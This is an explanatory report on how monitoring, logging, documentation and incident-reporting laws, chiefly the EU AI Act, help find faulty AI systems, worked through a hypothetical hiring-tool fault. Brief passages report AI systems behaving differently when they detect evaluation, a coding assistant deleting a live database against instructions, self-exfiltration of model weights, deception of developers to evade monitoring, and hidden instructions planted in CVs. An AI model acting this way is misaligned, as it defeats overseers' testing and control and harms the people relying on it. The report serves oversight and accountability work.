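# Monitoring, documentation and record-keeping requirements as tools for identifying problematic AI systems

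## What are these requirements, and how are they supposed to find a bad system?

Monitoring, documentation and record-keeping requirements are legal duties to keep written evidence about an AI system and to keep checking it once it is in use. They apply to the organisations that build AI systems and to those that use them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a full set of these duties for "high-risk" systems, those with uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The duties do not yet apply to hiring and similar uses. The legal news service Mondaq reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

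The practice is older than the law. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that by 2008 software engineers were converging on "DevOps", a way of working in which quality checks run through the whole life of a program. Under the newer laws, someone other than the maker may also need the evidence, to decide whether a system is harmful or unreliable and whether it should stay in use.

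### Three duties

Technical documentation is the written file on a system's purpose, design, data, testing and known limits. The maker writes most of it before release, so it describes what the system should do and how it performed in tests. A log is an automatic record of events while the system runs, such as inputs, outputs, software versions and human interventions, so it shows what the system did. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system after it enters real use. It involves comparing the log with the documentation, and both with what happened in the world. EU law calls the maker's part in this "post-market monitoring".

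Documentation, record-keeping and monitoring depend on one another. An error rate in a technical file is unconfirmed until somebody counts the system's errors in use. A log of ten million decisions doesn't show which ones were wrong. To find those, a reviewer needs ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome against which to check an output. Ground truth for a weather forecast is available the next day, but for many of the decisions that the AI Act covers, it takes years to become available or never does.

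### Who can see what

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses the system under its authority, such as a hospital or an employer. The regulator is usually a national "market surveillance authority". The affected person is, for example, someone who applied for a job or a loan.

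The provider knows the design, the training data, the test results and the date of every update, but it often knows little about how the system is used. According to earlier research cited by Rao and colleagues, developers of foundation models (large general models on which other firms build products) do not learn how customers use them unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. A deployer sees its own cases, and sometimes their outcomes, but it rarely sees inside the model and does not see other customers' problems. If forty employers use a system with the same fault, each may therefore mistake it for a temporary problem of its own.

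Regulators depend on what others send them and what they know to ask for. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools in hiring and promotion. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's own summary, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted, says the city also had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post the required bias audits.

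The affected person usually sees only the result. The comptroller found that job applicants are often unaware that an AI tool has screened them. In January 2026, a group of applicants sued Eightfold, which sells candidate-ranking tools to large US employers (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). They allege that the company gave them no way to view or correct the information it held on them (Fortune, 2026), though the excerpted complaint gives only their side. Rejected applicants do have one piece of evidence that nobody else has, which is their knowledge of whether they were qualified.

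### Six steps from failure to correction

Six things must happen for a fault to be corrected: a failure occurs; a log or a person records it; someone notices it, traces it to the system and reports it; and someone with the power to act does so.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group uses a tool to screen about 1,000 applications a month for nursing posts, and the tool rejects 60% of them. In March the provider ships an update with new software for reading CVs. The new software cannot read employment dates in a two-column layout, so the tool records those applicants as having no experience and rejects them, including a nurse with twelve years on intensive care wards. The rejection rate rises to 66%.

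Whether this is a failure depends on the documentation. If the provider documented that the tool estimates years of relevant experience from a CV with a given accuracy, a zero for this nurse is an error. If it documented only that the tool ranks candidates by "fit", nobody can show that her low score was wrong. Good documentation might also have prevented the fault, since a provider that must write down how it tested each update has a reason to test it on more than one layout.

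A useful log entry here would record the CV, the fields the software extracted from it, the score and the version number. An entry with only the score would omit the zero, which is the only visible sign of the cause. Even a firm that logs everything may store these records in different places. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they have persistent difficulty logging across distributed infrastructure, where parts of one system run on separate machines or at separate companies.

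Monitoring is meant to help someone notice the problem, which is easy to miss because the data never look alarming. Sixty extra rejections a month could mean a weaker pool of applicants. Somebody has to compare the weeks before and after the update, or read a sample of rejected CVs. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, coded 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases had brought the rest to light. That figure is surely too low as an estimate for all failures, because a fault that a firm catches and fixes quietly never enters a public database. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud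 services, where automated monitors can evidently do well, although people still reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Tracing the problem to its cause requires both the log and the documentation. The hospital also changed its job advertisement in March, and a new recruiter started. To rule these out as causes, an investigator needs the version number on each decision and the provider's record of what the update changed. Sidhu and colleagues divide such evidence into technical context (how people used the system, what it did, what permissions it had) and organisational context, such as later design changes and who approved them. Here the hospital holds most of the technical context, and the provider holds most of the organisational context.

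Someone then has to report the fault. The hospital can easily tell the provider, but EU law requires a report to an authority only for a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A fault that affects two-column CVs at random probably falls below this threshold. If that layout is standard in the countries where many foreign-trained nurses qualified, the fault looks more like discrimination and arguably meets the threshold, but nobody would know that without first sorting the rejections by country of training. Participants in the NIST workshops also spoke of a "lack of incentives to report incidents".

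Finally, acting on the problem involves more than repairing the CV reader. The hospital should reopen the applications it has rejected since March. It can do this only if it kept them and can tell which version of the tool scored each one. The provider should warn its other customers. It should also correct the technical file, or the next update may bring the fault back.

If the process breaks at any of these points, outsiders see a tool with no known problems. The losses also multiply. Suppose that each of the five steps after the failure works four times in five, independently of the others. The chance that a given failure ends in correction is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The numbers are illustrative, and real steps are not independent (a firm that logs badly probably monitors badly as well), but most faults can still get through even when each step usually works. Complaints from outside can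 bypass the early steps; for example, the nurse may telephone the hospital and insist that someone read her CV.

### What makes a system problematic

The word covers at least four different conditions, and they leave different traces.

Some systems never worked. They may rely on a signal unrelated to their task, and would have failed any sound test. Their performance doesn't change after release, so monitoring for change won't reveal the problem. Any evidence will be in the documentation, as a weak or missing test result.

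Other systems worked at first and then got worse. The hospital's tool got worse overnight when the provider updated it. A slower cause is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to correct outputs. If applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, the inputs have drifted. If the hospital opens a dementia unit and needs different skills, the same CV should get a different score. In these cases, the test results from before release were accurate but are now out of date.

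A system can also work well on average but fail a particular group. For example, if 500 of 10,000 applicants trained abroad, and a tool judges only 60% of them correctly but 96% of the others, its overall accuracy is 94.2%, which looks fine in a report. Only a breakdown by group exposes the problem, and the deployer can produce one only if it holds the relevant personal data.

The last kind of problematic system almost always behaves well but occasionally does severe damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Averages can't predict such a failure, and a log of the previous thousand uneventful sessions would have looked like proof that the assistant behaved well.

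### Reliability, safety and compliance

NASA defines reliability as the probability that an item will perform its intended function without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts a nearly identical definition from an international standard, with "ability" in place of "probability". For a system that makes separate decisions, reliability can be measured over a number of uses instead of a period of time. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the reliability over *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tool with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each use has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand uses without a failure.

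The phrase "under given conditions" matters because a system's reliability can change with its inputs. The hospital's tool fails on every two-column CV and on no other, so its reliability depends on how many applicants use that format, and a figure measured on last year's applicants may not hold for this year's.

Accuracy is also different from consistency. Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software), run each task several times and score its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is now the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always solves one half of its tasks and never the other half is 50% accurate, and so is an agent that has an even chance on every task. The first scores 1 on consistency and the second 0, and only the first has failures that a user can learn to avoid. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers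 found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Safety concerns the harm that follows, and a reliable system can be unsafe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes in Communications of the ACM that a gun is equally reliable when fired in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, but not equally safe. She concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, including its surroundings, and that no one can establish it for the software alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the other 1% would score well on any average.

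Legal compliance is separate from both. An employer in New York can post its bias audit, tell every applicant about the tool, and still run software that cannot read a date. An employer with an excellent tool can break the law by failing to disclose it. A regulator who checks whether documents exist is therefore checking compliance, and may learn nothing about the other two.

### Why testing before release is not enough

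Rao and colleagues give several reasons why thorough testing before release is not enough to prevent harm. These tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. AI outputs typically vary even when the input does not, so one good result does not guarantee the next. Providers build models into larger products with other components, which the common benchmarks do not cover. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests.

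Leveson raises a more basic objection, which applies to all software. There are too many possible inputs and internal states to test them all; one aircraft collision-avoidance system has an estimated 10⁴⁰ states. Also, a test can show only that software meets its requirements, and in the hundreds of software-related accidents that Leveson has examined, the requirements themselves were at fault. Those were physical accidents, but a hiring tool can fail in the same way if it correctly follows a badly chosen specification.

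So measurement has to continue after release. Rao and colleagues sorted this measurement into six categories, based on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The examples in the right-hand column apply the categories to the invented hospital.

| Category | What it checks | In the hiring case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Qualified nurses rejected, before and after the update |
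| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Applications that time out and get no score |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are good | How often recruiters overrule a score |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | CVs with hidden instructions to the tool |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether applicants received the required notice |
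| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on human flourishing | The same people shut out by every employer with the tool |

Functionality is the category closest to reliability, but the ground truth needed to assess it is often missing. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes correct labels for systems in use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The hospital will eventually learn how well the nurses it hired do the job, but never how well the rejected applicants would have done it. It therefore can't measure the error that matters most to applicants, which is rejecting someone who would have done well. The hospital could keep a complete technical file, log every decision and review the logs each week, and still not know how often its tool is wrong. What can a provider, a deployer or a regulator learn from records about a system whose reliability none of them can verify?

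## What does the law now require to be documented, logged and reported?

The EU AI Act contains the fullest set of these duties, but most of them have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time.

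Once the rules apply, the duties divide as follows.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | For how long | Step it serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | National authorities and outside assessors | Ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18) | Establishing that a failure occurred; tracing it |
| Ability to log (Article 12) | Provider | Whoever later needs the logs | The system's lifetime | Recording |
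| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Authorities, on request | At least six months | Recording; tracing |
| Opening records to authorities (Article 21) | Provider | An authority that gives reasons | As long as the records exist | Tracing; acting |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | The plan goes into the technical file | The system's lifetime | Noticing |
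| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Provider, and the authority if there is a risk | As long as it uses the system | Noticing; reporting; acting |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Market surveillance authority | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Reporting; acting |

### The technical file

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires a provider to write the technical documentation before it puts a system on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough information to check.

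The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the file's minimum contents under nine headings, several of which are relevant to the hypothetical hospital's hiring tool. The provider would have to describe what it designed the tool to optimise for, and the output and quality it expects. It would have to give the tool's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom customers will use it, explain why its performance metrics suit the tool, and include signed and dated test reports. The file must also describe relevant changes over the system's life, which should include the March update. A provider that promised only a ranking by "fit" would struggle to complete the file, so an investigator would probably have something to compare with the nurse's score.

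Providers still have a good deal of discretion. The list applies only "as applicable" to the system, and the provider initially decides which changes are relevant. The Act also sets no numerical minimum for accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, so a provider could write a complete and honest file about a mediocre system.

Few outsiders will read an AI system's technical documentation before something goes wrong. Notified bodies, which are assessors designated by governments, examine some systems before release. According to the European Union's amending regulation, this currently applies only to biometric systems among the uses listed in Annex III. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product and keeps the documentation in case an authority asks for it. A hospital that uses an AI system receives the instructions for use, not the technical documentation.

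Small and medium-sized firms could already supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to "small mid-caps", the next size up. The European Commission estimated that 8,250 more companies benefit from the small-firm reliefs. The law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the simplified route leaves many of the substantive requirements in place.

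The other change concerns firms that build on someone else's system. A company that turns a general document-reading tool into a CV screener, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it didn't design the core. The original provider must now give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". If the original provider knew that the tool had never worked on two-column pages, it would have to disclose this. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

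### Logs, and how long they last

The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetimes. For most uses, the Act doesn't specify what a log entry must contain. *Article 12*, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial online edition, instead requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

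It is arguable whether Article 12 requires the provider of the hospital's software to log the employment dates the software extracted from each CV, or only the final score. The purposes of logging favour including the dates, but a provider that logged only scores and version numbers could claim to have complied, and the text of the article does not plainly contradict that claim.

The Act sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. The logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator could use that information to reconstruct how the police came to stop the wrong person. But the Act requires the logs to include input data only when it led to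 a match, so the mandatory entries won't reveal if a system often fails to recognise people whose faces are in its database.

Technical standards should eventually define an adequate log. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. By 2025 the standards bodies had drafts of two standards that cover AI system logging: the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight. But the whole programme is behind schedule, and White & Case's briefing on the July amendment describes many of the standards and guidelines as still in development. Where no harmonised standard exists, Annex IV requires providers to describe in detail the solution they adopted. Two hiring tools could therefore keep quite different logs and both comply, and a regulator would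 have trouble comparing them.

The retention periods are also mismatched. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The minimum for logs is six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the provision, applies this to providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* applies it to deployers. If the hospital's tool went on sale in January 2028 and rejected the nurse that March, an investigator in 2037 could still read how the tool was meant to work, but the log of her rejection might have been deleted in September 2028.

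The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which for hiring surely means longer, since an employer can seldom judge a new nurse's work within half a year. Data-protection law favours shorter retention because CVs are full of personal data, and the Act lets that law prescribe a different period. Each party has to keep only the logs "under its control", and a hospital may control very few of them when the tool runs on the provider's servers.

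### What an authority can demand

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* requires a provider to hand over its documentation and logs when an authority makes a reasoned request. The provider does not have to send them to anyone routinely. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets, so far as they need it for their work. They can see source code only if they need it to assess the system and have found other tests insufficient.

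These are strong powers for tracing a fault that someone has already noticed, but they do little to help an authority notice one.

The amendment changed which authority asks for records. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole charge of most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for several areas, including critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. If a large AI laboratory sold the hospital a hiring tool that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory. If an independent firm licensed that model and built the same tool, a national authority would supervise the firm. In both cases the hospital, as an outside deployer, would answer to the national authority.

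Within its remit, the AI Office can enter premises, copy records and question staff. It can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance, which could save logs that are close to their six-month limit. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights ask the market surveillance authority, rather than the provider, for the provider's documents. The authority obtains them if necessary. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to approach the provider directly.

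### Monitoring after release

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to run a monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its life. The provider uses this data to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include accuracy, so the duty extends to finding out whether the AI system still works.

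The weak point of post-market monitoring is the supply of data, because Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide and gives the provider no power to compel them. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider "where relevant", so how much the provider learns depends heavily on the instructions it wrote. If the provider instructs the hospital to compare rejection rates before and after every update and report any jump, it should hear about the March fault within weeks. Without specific instructions like these, it may not hear about the fault at all.

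The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan. The amendment replaced this with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The guidance is to include a template, described in the recitals as voluntary. The legislators argued that this would let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. This has some merit because a hiring tool and a machine that controls a water supply fail in different ways. But authorities can't count on receiving the same measurements from two providers of the same kind of tool. The plan itself remains compulsory and forms part of the technical file.

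Deployers also have a duty to act, even without proof of a serious incident. If the hospital has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must stop using the tool. This duty arguably applies once a recruiter notices that the tool repeatedly gives foreign-trained nurses zero years of experience.

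### Serious incidents

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, an incident is serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed harms, so the AI system need not be the immediate cause. The most relevant harm for hiring, credit and public benefits is the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, because faulty systems in these areas rarely injure anyone. This criterion is also the hardest to apply, because an infringement, unlike a death, can only be established by a legal judgment, and a company has obvious reasons not to reach that judgment about its own product. The definition also doesn't say how serious an infringement must be, so read literally, it would cover unlawful discrimination against a single applicant.

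The provider must report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it must do so as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The limit is two days for critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If employers in three countries were using the faulty CV reader, and the fault amounted to discrimination, the provider might have two days.

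Providers can meet these limits by sending an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. For example, a provider that patched the CV reader and reported the incident the following week could breach this rule if it had not kept the old version. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

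The provider normally files the report. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

Providers report some incidents under other laws. For medical devices, and for systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a diagnostic tool contributes to a patient's death, the manufacturer reports the death under medical-device law. An authority that wanted to count every serious AI failure would need to combine several sets of reports.

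The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these requirements by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (European Commission, 2025). In the draft, the European Commission (2025) tried to align the Act's terms with the incident framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, so that companies could describe an incident in similar terms to different governments.

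The penalties for not reporting are less clear than the deadlines. Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Articles 72 and 73 are not among the provisions it lists. A national authority would have to rely on its own country's penalty rules, or argue that the missed report reveals a defect in the provider's quality management, which Article 99(4) does cover. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises directly, because the amendment lets it do so for a breach of any applicable provision.

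### Which systems escape

The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, which contains the rules on documentation, logs and deployers. The rules on monitoring and incident reports, Articles 72 and 73, are in Chapter IX and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they appear to bind nobody yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the article that defines those systems is postponed too. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

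That exemption will outlast the postponement. It applies to a system's "type and model", so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling more. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and still be selling it in 2032 with no technical file, no mandatory logs and no duty to report incidents, as long as it didn't change the design. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The hospital group's tool would come under the Act then if the group were a public body, but might never do so if it were private.

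A significant change ends the exemption. Under the Act's original recitals, such a change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A new CV reader might qualify, in which case the update that caused the hospital's problem could bring the tool under the full set of duties.

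This gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged or to describe their updates as minor. It also means that nobody would have a duty under the Act to measure the decline of a system with a frozen design, even though drift is a particular danger for such systems.

Systems in the Annex III areas can also be exempt from the high-risk requirements under Article 6(3) if the provider concludes that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before release, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The amendment removed the requirement to summarize the grounds for the assessment in the registration entry, so a journalist or a rejected applicant who looks up the system will see which exemption the provider claimed, but not its reasoning.

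### General-purpose models

Separate duties already apply to providers of the general-purpose models on which many of these systems run. Since 2 August 2025, every provider has had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 53 also requires providers to give information to the firms that build on their models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

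Providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. They must also track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Unlike Article 12, Articles 53 and 55 do not require automatic logs of what a model does in use.

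The Act contains no number of days for these reports. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, supplies them:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model's copying of itself to the outside
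- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

While the incident remains unresolved, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks. It files a final report within 60 days of the resolution and keeps the related documentation for five years, compared with a minimum of six months for a high-risk system's logs.

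Under the five-day category, a stolen copy of a model counts as a serious breach before anyone misuses it, whereas Article 3(49) requires some harm to have followed. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission has also published a template to encourage reports and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

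### The United States and South Korea

In the United States, by contrast, the two main state statutes on AI incidents apply mainly to the largest developers and do not cover tools like the hospital's.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and it reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. All developers above the computing threshold must report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

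- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

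Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the EU code would require a report within five days, but California's law would not require one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, the act closely follows California's definitions, but its reporting deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

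Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor them for declining performance and offer affected people a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver and reports it to OMB. The memorandum sets no deadline for reporting an incident to anyone outside the agency.

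South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both high-impact AI systems and very large models, much as the EU's act does. Operators of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending must manage risks, provide human oversight and keep documents showing what they did. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must also maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results of their risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

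| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | National rules; from the AI Office, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No practical effect before December 2027 |
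| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force |
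| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| OMB M-25-21 | A federal agency's use of high-impact AI | None for incidents | Agency's chief AI officer; OMB for waivers | No fine; the agency must stop using the system | In force |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, or a model above 10²⁶ operations | None fixed for incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won | In force; fines on hold for at least a year |

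The federal government may still override the two state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress had passed no such act by the autumn of 2026, so developers still had to report to California and prepare for New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

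## Can documentation expose a problem before anyone is harmed?

Documentation can expose a fault in three ways. A provider that must write down a test result may find that nobody ran the test. Someone who reads the finished file may spot a gap or a contradiction. Once the system is in use, someone can compare its behaviour with what the provider wrote. That comparison usually comes too late for the first people affected, but it can protect people who would be affected later.

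Whether documentation prompts a test depends on how specific its questions are. A provider can respond to "describe the system's performance" with a single flattering number, but must test the tool to answer "How accurately does the tool read employment dates from a two-column CV?" For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the AI Act's requirements for hiring tools into a checklist with guiding questions. They divide such a tool's work into extracting information from the CV, converting it into numbers, scoring the applicant and drawing up a shortlist, after which a person decides. They note that extraction remains difficult because CV layouts vary so much, yet few studies examine it as a separate component. In the hypothetical hospital case, a provider that documented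 each stage separately would have had to ask about the stage that failed. The team left empirical evaluation to later work, so nobody knows yet whether the checklist finds faults in practice.

A provider may be unable to answer even good questions about its system. Punzi and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case, in which the hiring tool runs on another company's general-purpose model. The tool's provider is responsible for compliance but may lack facts that only the model's maker knows. An honest provider would record that gap in its file, so a reader could at least see it.

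### What a reviewer can learn from a short entry

Suppose that the provider of the hospital's tool is about to release the March update, and its technical file contains this entry:

- Intended use: helping employers to identify suitable candidates
- Input: CVs as PDF or Word files
- Test data: 8,000 CVs from past applications, converted to plain text
- Result: 94% agreement with recruiters' decisions
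- Results by group: no significant difference between men and women
- Version tested: 1.0, November 2027
- Version for release: 1.1, March 2028

The intended use does not specify an occupation, so it is as hard to test as a promise to rank candidates by "fit". A customer could use the tool to choose surgeons or warehouse staff and stay within the stated purpose. A reviewer could infer that the provider has not decided what the tool is for or prefers not to commit itself. The reviewer should ask which jobs the 8,000 applicants applied for.

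The 94% figure measures agreement with recruiters, so a tool that copied the recruiters' mistakes would score well. The entry also omits what share of applicants the recruiters rejected. If they rejected 92%, a tool that rejected everybody would match their decisions 92% of the time, and 94% would be a poor result.

The provider reported a comparison of men with women but none by country of training, so agreement could be much lower than 94% for applicants who trained abroad. The provider may not have known where applicants trained, may never have run the comparison, or may have run it and left out the result. Any of these would justify a request for the data, but none would prove discrimination.

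The most useful clue is the mismatch between the input and the test data. Customers will upload PDF and Word files, but the provider tested the tool on plain text, so it never tested the software that reads a page layout. It also ran the test before it replaced that software. Anyone who compared those lines in February would have had reason to try the update on real files, and might have found the two-column fault before any nurse lost an interview. That person would probably have had to be on the provider's own staff, since outsiders rarely see a hiring tool's documentation before something goes wrong.

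### When the file no longer fits the system

Version numbers alone cannot show whether a file still describes the system in use, because no fixed number of changes makes a file out of date. One update was enough in March, but a hundred changes to the colour of the buttons would not matter.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", so someone has to judge which changes are substantial. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When a respiratory disease breaks out, mostly affecting older people, the provider repeatedly retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds a new type of explanation for each decision and constraints to reduce differences between age groups. The hospital's engineers make changes too. Accuracy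 stays stable, but clinicians find that the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families, and many want a full reassessment. The provider, which has sold licences to twelve institutions, insists that it is still the same system.

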